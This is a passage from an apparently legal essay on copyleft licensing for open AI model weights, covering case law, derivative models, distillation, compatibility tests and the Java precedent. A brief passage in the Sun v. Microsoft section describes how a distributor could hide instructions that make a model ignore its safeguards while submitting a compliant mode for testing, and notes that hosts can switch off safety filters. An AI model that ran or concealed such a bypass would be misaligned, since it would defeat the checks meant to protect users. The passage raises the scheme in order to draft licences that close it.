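Where a developer does hold copyright, the wording of the licence determines the legal effect of a breach. A *condition* limits the permission to copy, so someone who copies a work without meeting it infringes copyright. A *promise*, which US lawyers call a covenant, is separate from that permission, so someone who breaks it may still copy the work, and the owner can only claim breach of contract.

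A US appeals court applied this distinction to open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a project that made free software for controlling model railways. A company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names, copyright notices and description of changes that the licence required. The lower court treated these requirements as promises, reasoning that the licence broadly permitted copying and the company had merely failed to do other things it had agreed to do.

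The appeals court disagreed, because the licence allowed people to copy and change the files "provided that" they met the requirements, and under California law those words usually create a condition. The court also held that the terms mattered even though the software was free. Giving credit and recording changes helped the project attract users and contributors, which was an economic benefit.

Copyright can enforce a demand introduced by "provided that" only if it relates to the rights that copyright grants, as Henderson and Lemley explain. Whether a demand relates to those rights also mattered in *Sun v. Microsoft* (1999). In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), players of an online game broke its terms by using software that played for them. A US appeals court held that this was not copyright infringement because the ban on such software had too little to do with copying or adapting the game.

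In a model licence, "you may distribute a modified version provided that it passes the test" is a good candidate for a condition, because copyright lets an owner control distribution and adaptation. "You will not use the model to monitor your employees" looks more like a promise. If copyright does not cover the weights, however, even a well-worded condition has no copyright permission to limit, and the developer can rely only on contract.

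### What contract covers and whom it misses

A contract can impose almost any duty that the parties agree on. A licence could require people to keep records, run tests, report faults or refrain from certain uses, regardless of who wrote the weights.

Forming the contract is fairly easy. Most US courts hold website visitors to terms if the site gave them reasonable notice, and people who download Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official source must click to accept the terms. But Henderson and Lemley observe that people regularly re-upload models with the licence altered or missing. In the example, only Ana is bound. Ben might be liable if he had persuaded Ana to break her agreement, but not if he simply found the file.

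A flow-down clause tries to close this gap by requiring Ana to impose the same terms on whoever gets the model from her. If she does, Ben also has a contract. If she doesn't, the laboratory can sue Ana, but it has no claim against Ben or the thousands of people who may download from him. A single careless or dishonest distributor can therefore free all later recipients from the terms. This can't happen under the GPL, because copyright binds each recipient separately.

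American law adds a further obstacle. Federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, and contract is a matter of state law. US courts disagree about how far this goes:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a Chicago appeals court enforced terms against the commercial use of a telephone database that copyright did not protect. It reasoned that a contract binds only its parties, while copyright binds everyone. Many courts follow it.
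- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a New York appeals court rejected a claim by a lyrics website that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The website did not own the lyrics, and its contract claim tried to control copying, which is the business of copyright.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge rejected claims by the social network X against a company that collected public posts. The judge objected that X was using standard terms for hundreds of millions of people to build a private copyright system.

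Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to fare worst under the stricter approach. Rules on responsible use have a better chance, because they concern privacy, fraud or safety more than copying. Courts also usually enforce a promise to pay.

This is awkward for copyleft, whose most characteristic terms concern copying and changing a work. A clause that forbids distributing any modified model that fails a test looks a lot like control over adaptations, while one that requires distributors to run the test and publish the score is closer to a promise to pay, because it asks for something copyright does not cover. A drafter who relies on contract in the United States would be wise to include the second clause even if the first is the real aim, and to write the licence so that a court can strike out one without the other.

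### Who can sue under a copyleft licence

US courts have treated the GPL as a contract as well as a copyright licence. Artifex offered its document program Ghostscript under either the GPL or a paid commercial licence. It sued Hancom, a South Korean company that had built Ghostscript into its office software without paying or publishing the source code. Hancom argued that it had never signed a contract.

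In 2017 a federal court in California let Artifex's contract claim against Hancom go ahead, because Artifex had plausibly argued that Hancom accepted the GPL by using Ghostscript and stating publicly that it did so under that licence. The court also declined to dismiss the claim as merely a copyright claim, since copyright itself does not require anyone to publish source code. It later accepted that the price of a commercial licence could be used to measure Artifex's loss. The companies settled before trial, so there was no final judgment on whether Hancom had broken a contract.

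The Ghostscript ruling is helpful for enforcing duties such as publishing a test score. It is less helpful for calculating damages, since a model steward may not sell a commercial licence whose price a court could use. Artifex also undoubtedly owned the copyright in its program, whereas a court asked to enforce similar terms for weights might worry more about creating a new kind of ownership.

A California lawsuit is testing whether users can enforce copyleft too. The Software Freedom Conservancy bought a Vizio television that ran Linux and other copyleft programs, asked for the source code and was dissatisfied with the response. In October 2021 it sued in state court as a buyer, not as an author of the software. It mainly argues that buyers are third-party beneficiaries, people who can enforce a contract between others because the contract was meant to benefit them. In December 2023 the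 court ruled that copyright law did not preempt the contract claim, as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) reported.

Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) describes a December 2025 decision that version 2 of the GPL does not oblige a manufacturer to let owners reinstall changed software or to keep the device working afterwards. The Conservancy answered that it had never claimed the device must keep working. The decision suggests that a model licence should not rely on implied duties. If a court will not read a duty to share source code as requiring that changed software still work on a particular device, it is unlikely to read one as requiring that a changed model still work with a particular network.

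In February 2026 the court sent the question of buyers' rights to a jury because the evidence about what the licence was meant to do was in dispute. The jury is also to consider the Conservancy's simpler argument that its employee made a contract with Vizio directly by accepting an offer of source code displayed on Vizio's televisions. A tentative ruling had favoured the Conservancy on this point, but in February the court found that the parties still disagreed about who had requested the code and when.

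The trial has been delayed repeatedly. The court took a January 2026 date off its calendar (Kühn, 2026, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*), and a date in August followed. In early December 2026, the Software Freedom Conservancy still listed the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026".

The drafter of a new licence need not wait for the verdict, because much of the argument about buyers' rights is over what version 2 of the GPL was meant to do. A new licence can state that the steward and every later recipient may enforce its terms. The steward could then sue Ben if Ana had passed the terms on to him, even though the steward was not a party to their contract. The clause would not help if Ana had passed on no terms, because there would be no contract with Ben for anyone to enforce.

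### Whether copyleft in training data binds the model

If developers can't establish rights in the weights, perhaps the people who wrote the training data can. The Contextual Copyleft AI licence depends on this idea. A programmer whose GPL code was used to train a model might argue that the model is a version of that code and that its developer must publish it under the GPL.

In *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, mjbommar, a contributor to an Open Source Initiative forum, describes an extreme case, training a tiny model to memorise and reproduce the Linux kernel's 1994 source code, which is under version 2 of the GPL. The contributor then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence and asked whether any encoding could really cancel the GPL's terms. The model has five million weights, or about 10 megabytes at 16 bits each, enough to hold the whole program. It is hard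 to see why this file should escape the GPL when a compressed archive of the same code would not.

Large models hold much less of what they learn from. Franceschelli and colleagues, who regard training as a form of compression, use Meta's Llama 3 as an example. Its training text came to about 15 trillion tokens, each of which takes at least 17 bits to record, and the model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each. That gives

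(15 × 10¹² × 17) ÷ (70 × 10⁹ × 16) ≈ 228.

The data was over 200 times larger than the weights, so the model can have kept only a small part of it word for word, but it does keep some passages. Given the first word of Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the model assigned a probability of 0.2 to "green", compared with 0.003 for "red" or "blue". It then gave each remaining word a probability above 0.9. No rule of English makes those words likely, so the model must have memorised the sentence.

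Two European courts ruled differently on memorised material in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics, even though they existed only as numbers spread across its weights. It also held that the EU's exception for text and data mining did not apply, because the exception allows copying for analysis but not lasting storage of works in a model. The judgment was not final when the court issued it.

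Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial, since it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It then argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

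The results can be reconciled because GEMA could show that the model reproduced particular works, whereas the London court proceeded on the basis that the model did not store the photographs. The cases suggest that authors have a much stronger claim over passages they can extract from a model than over a model that merely learned from their work.

Even where a model contains copies, the licence may not apply, because the EU's mining exception lets developers copy material they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right. Szkalej and Senftleben conclude that the Creative Commons community must choose between two options. It can accept that such exceptions override ShareAlike terms, which would then have little effect on AI. Alternatively, it can reserve its rights and permit training in return for ShareAlike duties on the model, its outputs or both. Duties on outputs would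 need a whole chain of contracts, with the weakness shown in the example of Ana and Ben. They also find that existing licences define "adapted material" in a way that is hard to apply to a trained model.

Shuji Sado, who chairs the Open Source Group Japan, surveyed the wider theory in a 2025 essay, *The Current State of the Theory that GPL Propagates to AI Models Trained on GPL Code*. Sado finds that people have largely stopped discussing it since the debates over GitHub Copilot, but that two lawsuits keep it alive: GEMA's and a US class action in which programmers accuse GitHub and others of breaching open-source licences. In Sado's view, nobody has completely refuted the theory, but it faces strong legal and practical objections.

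### Why a copied passage would not put the whole model under the GPL

Suppose a programmer proves that a company's model has memorised 200 lines of a GPL program, and that the company distributed those lines without permission and has no exception to rely on. A court would usually award damages and order the company to stop, but the company could choose how to comply. It could withdraw the model, train it to forget the lines, buy a separate licence from the programmer or publish the model under the GPL. If it chose the GPL, it would have to license the entire model if a court regarded the model and the 200 lines as one work, because the GPL requires a distributor to license the whole of a combined work. But the GPL is an offer of permission, and a company does not automatically accept it by infringing.

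Publishing the model under the GPL may not be possible if the model has also memorised text under conflicting licences. It would also achieve little if copyright does not cover the rest of the weights. The licence would then bind later recipients only because of the 200 lines, and anyone who removed those lines could ignore it.

Whether a model's outputs are derivative works is a separate question. Remind's developer added a notice to the reminder program, which is under version 2 of the GPL, that a model trained on its code may be a derivative work and would then have to carry the same licence. In *Is it free software?*, a comment on the news site LWN, rfontana (2026) replied that a model could be a derivative of the code without its output being one, or the output could be a derivative without the model being one.

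A network of compatible copies therefore can't depend on copyleft training data for its legal force. The data's authors might have a claim over recognisable passages, but a duty to keep a model's interfaces or safeguards is unrelated to those passages.

### Which right supports which duty

None of these rights both binds people like Ben and is reasonably certain to cover open weights. A cautious licence would state its main duties as conditions, in case copyright or the database right applies. It would also repeat them as contractual promises that later recipients and the steward can enforce, and reserve the network's name for models that pass the test.

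| Right | Does it bind people who never accepted terms? | Duties it could support | Main weakness for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the weights | Yes | Conditions on copying, changing and distributing, including a compatibility test | Weights may have no human author and may be purely functional |
| Copyright in code, documents or memorised text | Yes, if they copy that material | Sharing that material on the same terms | People can replace the code or train away the text |
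| EU database right | Yes, within the EU | Conditions on extracting or republishing a substantial part | Weights may not be a database, and only EU makers qualify |
| Trade secrets | Only if they knew or should have known of a breach of confidence | Confidentiality before release | Publication ends the secret |
| Patents | Yes, in countries that granted the patent | Conditions on using a patented design or method | Removing the method avoids the patent |
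| Trade marks | Yes, if they use the name in trade | Passing a test before using a name or badge | People can rename the model |
| Contract | No | Tests, records, reports, use restrictions and passing on the terms | One distributor who omits the terms breaks the chain; US copyright law may override some terms |

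## Defining which models are derivatives and when duties begin

Whichever right a licence relies on, its drafter has to decide which new models it covers and which acts trigger its duties. The GPL covers copies and adaptations of the original, and its main duties begin when someone else receives a copy. These rules suit ordinary software fairly well, but they fit AI models less well because a new model can draw heavily on an existing one without copying any of its weights, and most users of a model never receive a copy.

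### What passes from one model to another

The GPL can bind people who change or share weights only if copyright covers the weights. Assuming it does, exact copies are the easy case, because anyone who distributes one must pass on the licence and the source.

A quantised model contains a rounded version of every original weight, so it is probably an adaptation, much as a compressed photograph is still the photograph. The distributor's duties are less clear. Developers often prefer to fine-tune the full-precision weights, so someone who distributes only a 4-bit copy may be withholding the preferred form for making changes.

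A fine-tuned model has the same structure as the original and usually nearly the same numbers, so the GPL should cover it.

A separate adapter contains none of the original weights but is useless without the model its author trained it for. The GPL exempts separate works distributed alongside the licensed one, unless they are "by their nature extensions of the covered work". A company that ships an adapter together with its base model therefore can't rely on the exemption. If the company ships only the adapter and tells customers to download the base model themselves, it distributes none of the original weights. The GPL would then cover the adapter only if a court accepted that it is itself an adaptation of the model. Otherwise, the company could sell a closed improvement to a GPL model.

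When someone merges two models by averaging their weights, every weight in the result depends on both originals, and nobody can separate them again. If one original is under the GPL, the GPL applies to the whole merged model, so the other original's licence must allow this.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that 7% of model downloads go to models made through two or more rounds of derivation. A definition of derivatives has to include derivatives of derivatives, or it would not cover these models.

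Distillation transfers a model's behaviour to a new model without copying its weights. A developer may train the new model to match the original's probabilities for each possible next word, or train it on text that the original generated. The GPL's definition of modifying probably covers neither method. The GPL covers a program's output only if the content of that output makes it a covered work. That might apply when a model reproduces a GPL-licensed program, but not when it answers a chemistry question.

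A program that calls a model sends it a request and receives an answer, so the program contains no part of the model. inno3's draft "AI Model Component Note" of June 2026 covers the opposite case, a copyleft program that contains a model. It treats the model as part of the program if the program includes it and would not work as intended without it. A model stays separate if it is only stored on the same disk as the program, or if the program calls it through a public interface. A licence drafter could apply the same test to software built around a copyleft model.

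### Turning licences into rules

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*, examined how existing licences cope with such cases, and revised the paper for a conference in 2026. They built a program, MG Analyzer, that checks AI projects against machine-readable versions of more than 40 licences. It works in four steps:

1. The user describes the project in a few lines of Python, listing the models, datasets and code, their licences, and what the developer did with them. The vocabulary has actions such as combining, modifying, training and distilling. It also separates raw material, such as weights, from compiled programs and online services.
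2. The analyser turns the description into a graph and works out what each product contains. If model C contains model A, anyone who fine-tunes C also fine-tunes A and needs A's permission.
3. It applies the licence rules. Each rule lists the inputs, actions and outputs that trigger it. Under one GPL rule, combining code with other code produces a derivative, which needs a GPL-compatible licence. The rule then attaches the GPL's usual duties, such as disclosing the source, to anyone who publishes the derivative.
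4. Once every product has a licence, the analyser checks whether those licences allow the developer to publish or sell the result. It then lists notices, warnings and errors.

The GPL rule mentions only code. To apply it to models, Duan and colleagues treated weights and text as source code in their analyser. They wanted to catch every possible legal risk, so their results show how far the GPL might reach, not what a court would decide. The analyser has no action for quantisation or separate adapters, so it doesn't test the adapter loophole.

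### Selling a combined model or its output

In the main experiment, a developer combines models A and B into model C, which contains both in full. The developer then sells either access to C as an online service or text that C generates. Duan and colleagues ran this experiment with real models under different licences, and left out model B in some runs.

| Models and licences | Selling access to the model | Selling its output |
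|---|---|---|
| PhoBERT (AGPL) combined with CKIP-Transformers (GPL) | Combined model falls under the AGPL; seller must disclose source | No duty to disclose |
| PhoBERT (AGPL) alone, unmodified | No duty to disclose | No duty to disclose |
| MPT-Chat (Creative Commons, non-commercial, ShareAlike) combined with Command R+ (Creative Commons, non-commercial) | Error: commercial use forbidden | No error |
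| A model under MG-BY-OS, their own open-source licence | Seller must disclose source | No duty to disclose |
| A model under MG-BY-NC, their own non-commercial licence | Error: commercial use forbidden | Error: commercial use forbidden |

In the first three runs, the analyser also warned that those licences were not written for models. The combined model in the third run did not inherit MPT-Chat's ShareAlike condition, apparently because the analyser treated the model as a collection of two works instead of an adaptation. An averaged merge, which the analyser classes as a different action, might give a different result.

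The AGPL requires a host to offer source code only if the host has modified the program, so a company can sell access to an unmodified AGPL model without having to offer its users the source. This does little harm to software users, who can get the unmodified source from the original publisher if they know which program they are using. Users of a hosted open-weight model can likewise get the model from its publisher if the host names it.

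A host can change how a model behaves without changing its weights, by adding hidden instructions or switching off a separate filter that screens dangerous requests. It is unclear whether either would count as modifying the model under the AGPL. The unmodified model would still pass any test of the model alone that the original passes. In a network of compatible copies, a compatibility requirement would therefore have to apply to the whole service that users interact with, including the instructions and filters around the weights.

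The AGPL's limit has a legal reason, though. Copyright clearly lets an owner control adaptations, but it is less certain that it lets an owner control who runs an unmodified copy for other people. A duty on hosts of unmodified models would probably depend more on contract.

The gap for outputs appears in every run except the last. Duan and colleagues regard it as a way around the licence, but it also matches how people expect tools to work, since they would not want a letter to fall under the GPL because its author used a GPL word processor. Selling a model's poems or summaries does not harm a network of copies. The gap matters mainly when someone uses the outputs to train a replacement that lacks the original's safeguards.

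### Whether someone can close a GPL model

Duan and colleagues make the stronger claim that a licensee can close a GPL-licensed model without violating any terms. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, an article about models accessed through cloud services, presents this as only one plausible reading. The experiment does not settle the question because it included no run with a GPL model alone.

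A company that fine-tunes a GPL-licensed model and sells only online access to it can keep the new weights secret, just as it could with changes to GPL software that it runs on its own server.

Now suppose the company sells the fine-tuned weights to hospitals, which run the model on their own machines. The GPL requires the company to supply the source and to license the whole modified work under the GPL, so it cannot impose closed terms, however "source" is defined. If the weights are the source, because developers change a model by training its weights further, the hospitals already have the source and may copy, alter and publish it. If weights are more like compiled code, as inno3 argues, the company must also give the hospitals other material, including its training code and a description of its data.

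The GPL applies to any copyrightable work that its owner releases under it, and the duty to license the whole work does not depend on the terms "source code" and "object code", even if, as the company could argue, those terms don't fit weights. So the claim holds for hosted services and probably for distilled models, and it holds in every case if copyright does not cover weights. It fails for modified weights that a company distributes in a country where copyright covers them.

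If the weights count as source, the company could comply fully without telling the hospitals which examples it used for fine-tuning. That would make it harder for the hospitals to find out why the model's behaviour had changed.

### Two copyleft licences written for models

The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0* adapts network copyleft to AI. It defines a "model" as weights, biases, parameters, optimiser states (numbers that training software keeps between steps) and any other by-products of training. A "derived model" is any model based on the licensed one. "Modifying" includes training a model in any way or combining it with another, so the licence covers fine-tunes and merges, and probably adapters too. Its definition of "source code" includes models but excludes training datasets, which largely settles that weights count as source.

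The licence requires anyone who modifies the software and lets people use it over a network to give those users a reasonable way to get the source, such as a download link. As under the AGPL, hosts of unmodified models have no such duty. The licence does not cover outputs. It also does not define "based on", so it is unclear whether a model distilled from the original's internal signals counts as derived.

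The licence's larger weakness is that it lets recipients use the software under the AGPL instead, which contains none of these definitions. Someone who sells a closed adapter could choose the AGPL and argue that training an adapter does not modify the model.

MG-BY-OS goes further on both boundaries. Duan (2025) submitted the licence to the Open Source Initiative for approval as *ModelGo Attribution-OpenSource License, Version 2.0*. Its derivatives include any new model developed by transferring patterns from the original's weights, activations (the signals inside a running model) or outputs, with distillation and synthetic data given as examples. It also counts offering the model as a hosted service as distribution, even if the host has not changed the model. Distributors must provide the source, keep the notices, state any changes and put derivatives under the same licence. Outputs remain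 free to share with a notice that they may contain AI-generated content.

The hosting clause names the licensed materials "or any part thereof" but not derivatives. A fine-tuned model presumably contains part of the original, and the broader wording about other methods of distribution should cover it anyway. But a model distilled from the original's outputs contains no part of the original. A drafter could avoid a dispute over what the clause covers by naming both the licensed materials and their derivatives.

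Pamela Chestek, an open-source lawyer who reviewed the licence, found another ambiguity. The licence covers "the Model and/or Complementary Materials", and the complementary materials include scripts and manuals. Chestek (2025), *ModelGo Attribution-OpenSource License, Version 2.0*, asks whether someone who receives the model with its scripts may pass on the model alone, and whether someone who writes new scripts for a modified model must release those too. She points out that such faults are hard to repair because open-source licences last for decades and changing one can take years.

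### How far a clause on distillation can reach

Several licences already count distilled models as derivatives. The *开放原子模型许可证 第一版*, or OpenAtom Model License, lists distillation alongside fine-tuning and quantisation. Meta's Llama 2 licence forbids using the model's outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. A copyleft clause would instead permit distillation and require the new model to carry the same licence.

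In *Please review revised ModelGo licenses*, Duan (2025) defended such a clause by comparing outputs to source code. Duan argued that developers are keen on distillation because a large collection of outputs contains a model's knowledge and reasoning patterns, whereas people are less keen to extract knowledge from books written in Word. This explains why a developer would want the clause, but it does not give the developer a right over the outputs.

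By mid-2025, Duan had narrowed the definition. The National University of Singapore's *ModelGo Attribution-ShareAlike License Version 2.0* (2025), or MG-BY-SA, which appears to have replaced MG-BY-OS, counts a distilled model as a derivative only if its developers meant it to replicate or approximate the original's behaviour. Chestek replied that this made matters worse, because copyright protects expression and a model that merely behaves like another is very unlikely to be a derivative work. Chestek also argued that the clause broke the ninth rule of the Open Source Definition, which says a licence must not restrict other software. The lawyer Carlo Piana agreed, and in *ModelGo Attribution License, Version 2.0* (2025) was willing to discuss covering attempts to recreate the same expression or data, but not attempts to reach an equivalent result.

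In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant argued from contract rather than copyright. Someone who downloads a model with its licence may have agreed to use the same licence for any model they distil from it and distribute. That promise can bind them even if nobody owns the outputs. But someone who only queries the model through a host's interface, or collects its answers from public websites, may never have seen the licence and so never agreed to it.

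Another participant compared the clause to drawing software whose maker claimed licensing control over every picture its users drew, which nobody would accept as open source. The first participant replied that the clause covers only new models that depend on the licensed one, and binds only people who accepted the condition. This distinction is fair, but as the first participant acknowledged, the clause still conflicts with the ninth rule.

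Under the contract argument, the clause applies to Ana if she downloads a model under MG-BY-SA and distils it. If she publishes 100,000 of the model's answers as a dataset and Ben trains a model on them, Ben is not bound, because he has made no promise. The licence's wording does not cover his model either, because it applies only to models created by "You", the person who accepted the licence.

A licence could require hosts to include the distillation term in their own terms of service, which would bind their customers but not people who find the model's outputs elsewhere. The newsletter article *distilling the arguments down* notes that AI companies have generally used contract terms rather than intellectual property against distillation. OpenAI's terms, for instance, forbid using outputs to develop competing models.

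Duan withdrew MG-BY-SA from review in December 2025. In *Output derivatives clause*, Duan (2025) conceded that the approach had little support in copyright law and that nobody could reliably verify whether distillation had occurred. Duan also worried that, without this approach, large-scale distillation might lead companies to stop releasing open models and offer only services whose terms forbid distillation.

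Duan (2026) circulated a revised text in April that separates "Derivative Materials", made by changing the model itself, from "Extracted Models", trained on its outputs. Both must stay under the licence, and an extracted model also needs a notice of its origin. Duan accepts that this does not fit the Open Source Definition.

The separation is worth copying even in a licence that treats extracted models more leniently. If a court strikes out the clause on outputs, the clause on fine-tunes and merges can survive. A drafter could define derivatives as follows:

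- any model that contains the original's weights or numbers calculated from them, including quantised copies and merges;
- any model that someone trained starting from those weights;
- any adapter or similar file made to change the original's behaviour;
- any derivative of one of these.

A separate clause could cover models distilled by people who accepted the licence. It would reach only some distilled models, so the network could not rely on it to preserve safeguards.

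### Choosing the trigger

The GPL imposes no duties for private changes, and there are good reasons for a network licence to do the same. Researchers need to break safeguards to study them, and a steward couldn't see most private experiments anyway.

Licences differ in how they treat internal use. Under the GPL, a company may give a model to contractors or a cloud provider that work only on its behalf without triggering the duty to share source. The AGPL and the Fair AI Public License refer to "users" who interact with a modified program over a network, which on a literal reading includes the company's own staff. MG-BY-OS avoids this problem because its duties begin with distribution to a third party. A new licence should specify whether a subsidiary counts as a third party, or a company could serve customers through a subsidiary and call the use internal.

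The duties should apply whether a derivative is sold or given away. The GPL imposes the same duties in both cases, and a model without safeguards is no safer when it is free. The duty to pass a compatibility test should begin before release, because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

The last column of the table sets out possible triggers for a network licence; no published licence contains them.

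| Act | GPL | AGPL and Fair AI Public License | MG-BY-OS | Possible network licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private use or changes | No duty to share | No duty to share | No duty to share | No duty |
| Internal deployment | No duty to share | Arguably, offer source to staff who use a modified version over a network | No duty to share | No duty, if only staff and contractors use it |
| Hosting an unmodified model | None | None | Provide licence, notices and source | Name the model; test the service if added instructions or filters change its behaviour |
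| Hosting a modified model | None | Offer source to users | Provide source under the same licence | Pass the test before opening the service |
| Selling copies of a modified model | Provide source under the same licence | Provide source under the same or a compatible licence | Provide source under the same licence | Pass the test before the first delivery |
| Publishing a modified model free of charge | Same as for sale | Same as for sale | Same as for sale | Pass the test before release |
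| Selling or publishing outputs | None, unless the output is itself a covered work | None under Fair AI; same as the GPL under the AGPL | State that they may contain AI-generated content | None for ordinary outputs; separate clause for training a distilled model |

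## Writing a compatibility requirement that can be tested

A requirement that a model pass a test before release means little unless the licence states what the test measures, how well the model must do and what happens if it fails. No published model licence specifies all three. A 1996 agreement for the programming language Java did, and the lawsuit that followed exposed several mistakes that drafters can avoid.

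### Java's compatibility tests

Sun Microsystems created Java so that one program could run on any operating system. Each system needs a virtual machine, a program that carries out Java's instructions there. If two virtual machines behave differently, a Java program may work on one and fail on the other. In March 1996 Microsoft agreed to pay Sun $3.75 million a year for the right to change Java and include it in Microsoft products.

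Sun Microsystems and Microsoft's *Technology License and Distribution Agreement* (1996) defined compatibility as passing a set of tests that Sun supplied. The main terms were:

1. Sun provided the tests free of charge. It could designate at most two new versions of Java a year as "significant".
2. Microsoft then had six months to deliver a version that passed the tests for the significant release. If it failed despite all reasonable efforts, the companies had to negotiate an extension in good faith.
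3. After that delivery, any new Microsoft product with Java in it could include only the compatible version. Products already in outside testing were exempt.
4. Sun's own new versions had to pass their own tests and those for the previous two versions, apart from agreed bug fixes.
5. If Microsoft reported an error in a test, it could ignore the affected part until Sun corrected it.
6. Microsoft could write extensions, but their names had to begin with "COM.ms" and it had to publish their specifications or, for some, the source code.

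The fourth and fifth terms restrained Sun, which wrote the tests and also competed with Microsoft. A model licence needs similar terms if its steward also sells models.

Microsoft soon added two keywords and three other commands to its Java compiler, which made Windows features easier to use. Programs that used them could fail Sun's tests. Microsoft also left out the Java Native Interface, which Sun had added to connect Java programs with code written for a particular system. Sun sued Microsoft in October 1997.

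Microsoft's compiler had a mode that switched the additions off, and Microsoft argued that the agreement required only that such a mode exist. In *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corporation*, a US appeals court found considerable evidence against this reading (Schroeder, 1999). Requiring a compiler to include a compatible mode does not make every other mode acceptable.

A distributor could ship a model with two sets of hidden instructions, one that keeps the safeguards and one that tells the model to ignore them, and submit the model for testing with only the first set. A licence should therefore require the model to pass in every mode that the distributor offers.

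### Why Sun lost its copyright injunction

Sun persuaded the courts that Microsoft had probably broken the agreement, but not that the breach infringed copyright. In November 1998 the trial court restricted Microsoft's distribution of incompatible Java products. The appeals court set that order aside in August 1999, because Sun first had to show that the compatibility terms were limits on its copyright licence rather than separate promises.

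In *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* (Whyte, 2000), the trial judge held that Sun had not shown that Microsoft's permission to change and distribute Java depended on passing the compatibility tests. The clauses granting that permission did not mention the tests. The separate licence for the "Java Compatible" logo covered only products that had passed them, so the two companies evidently knew how to make a permission depend on a test but had not done so for the software itself.

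The agreement's remedies also weakened Sun's case. Microsoft had 30 days to correct an ordinary breach before Sun could claim money, and a year to correct a deliberate breach of the compatibility terms before Sun could end the licence. An immediate copyright injunction would have made these periods pointless. A drafter who wants both a grace period and a condition should say that permission to distribute a failing version is suspended during the grace period.

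Sun did better with the logo. In March 1998 the trial court barred Microsoft from putting it on products that failed the tests, and Microsoft did not appeal. Whyte later observed that losing a logo disrupts a company much less than having to rewrite a product before selling it.

In a companion order, also called *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* (Whyte, 2000), the judge restored part of the injunction under California's unfair competition law. Sun had asked the court to make Microsoft support the missing interface, keep the compatible mode as the default and warn programmers that code using Microsoft's additions would run only on its virtual machine. The judge stressed Microsoft's market power, which might have made its incompatible version the standard in practice. A steward could hardly use this argument against a hobbyist who publishes an incompatible model.

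The companies settled in January 2001. According to Pinsent Masons' *Sun and Microsoft settle their dispute over Java*, Microsoft accepted a permanent ban on using the compatibility trade mark, and Sun let it keep shipping an outdated version of Java essentially unchanged. Sun's executive vice president said that Microsoft had been offered compatibility or termination and had chosen termination. Sun could not use the tests to keep Microsoft compatible, only to make it leave the Java network.

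### Licences that ask for a new name

LaTeX, a system for typesetting documents, has a milder rule. Its users expect a document to look the same on every computer, but it may not if someone has quietly replaced one of LaTeX's files with a changed version.

Version 1.2 of the LaTeX Project's licence (1999) allowed people to distribute a modified file only under a different filename. Distributors also had to forbid later recipients from giving any descendant of the file its original name. Old documents would therefore keep loading the original file, and users would get the modified one only if they requested it by name.

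Later versions relaxed this rule. Version 1.3c (LaTeX Project, 2008), the latest listed in LaTeX Project's *Current version of the LPPL*, lets a modified file keep its name if it clearly identifies itself as modified wherever the original would have displayed its identity to the user. The distributor must also describe the changes and either include the original or explain how to get it. These two duties do not apply if the new work isn't meant to replace the original, for example if someone reuses a few lines for a completely different task.

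The Artistic License 2.0, used for much Perl software, requires people who distribute a modified version to document how it differs from the original. They must also either offer their changes to the original author, let recipients share the modified version freely, or rename it and make sure it can be installed alongside the original.

The older LaTeX rule would suit models well, because many programs download a model by name automatically. If a changed model kept that name, those programs would start using it without anyone deciding to switch. A notice that the model displays to users would help less, since its answers may go only to another program. The exemption for works that are not replacements is also worth copying. Someone who turns a chat model into a tool for sorting X-ray reports is not offering a substitute for the original.

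### When a network may refuse a modified version

Version 3 of the GPL provides a different remedy for consumer devices. A company that sells a phone with GPL software in it must usually give the owner the information needed to install a modified version. The Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Final Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) explains that whether a product is a consumer device depends on how that type of product is typically used, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by labelling a phone "for professionals".

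The company may not stop the modified software from working merely because someone changed it. But section 6 lets a network operator deny access if the modification "materially and adversely affects the operation of the network" or breaks the network's rules and protocols for communication. The operator may therefore disconnect a phone that its owner has changed to transmit on forbidden frequencies, but this exception does not cover a phone whose owner has only redesigned the menus. In both cases the owner may keep the modified software and share it.

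*Re: GPLv3 comedy unfolding* (Terekhov, 2007), a mailing list post, reproduces the drafters' explanation that they deliberately wrote the part about rules and protocols in general terms. They wanted network providers to develop reasonable policies from it. A model licence would need to be more specific, because "adversely affects the network" could otherwise mean anything the steward disliked.

### What current model licences pass on

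Existing model licences restrict what people do with a model and say much less about how a modified model must behave. Chae and colleagues found use policies for 106 of the 500 popular models in their January 2026 sample. Developers attach these policies in several ways:

- The OpenRAIL licences list forbidden uses in the licence itself and pass them on through their flow-down clause.
- Meta's Llama licences incorporate a separate acceptable use policy. Distributors must supply a copy of the licence with the model or anything derived from it.
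- Google's Gemma terms refer to a prohibited use policy. Distributors must include its restrictions as an enforceable term in their own agreements with recipients.
- DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, attached use restrictions to the licence for its main models but released its distilled models under the MIT licence and the terms of the models they were based on.
- Alibaba published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither their model cards nor their permissive licences mention it.

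The last arrangement is the weakest. Chae and colleagues point out that Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without requiring anyone to accept further terms, so a policy on a separate web page may conflict with the licence and have no legal effect. Custom licences with built-in restrictions covered 17.8% of the 500 models and Gemma's terms another 3.4%, so such restrictions were still common in early 2026.

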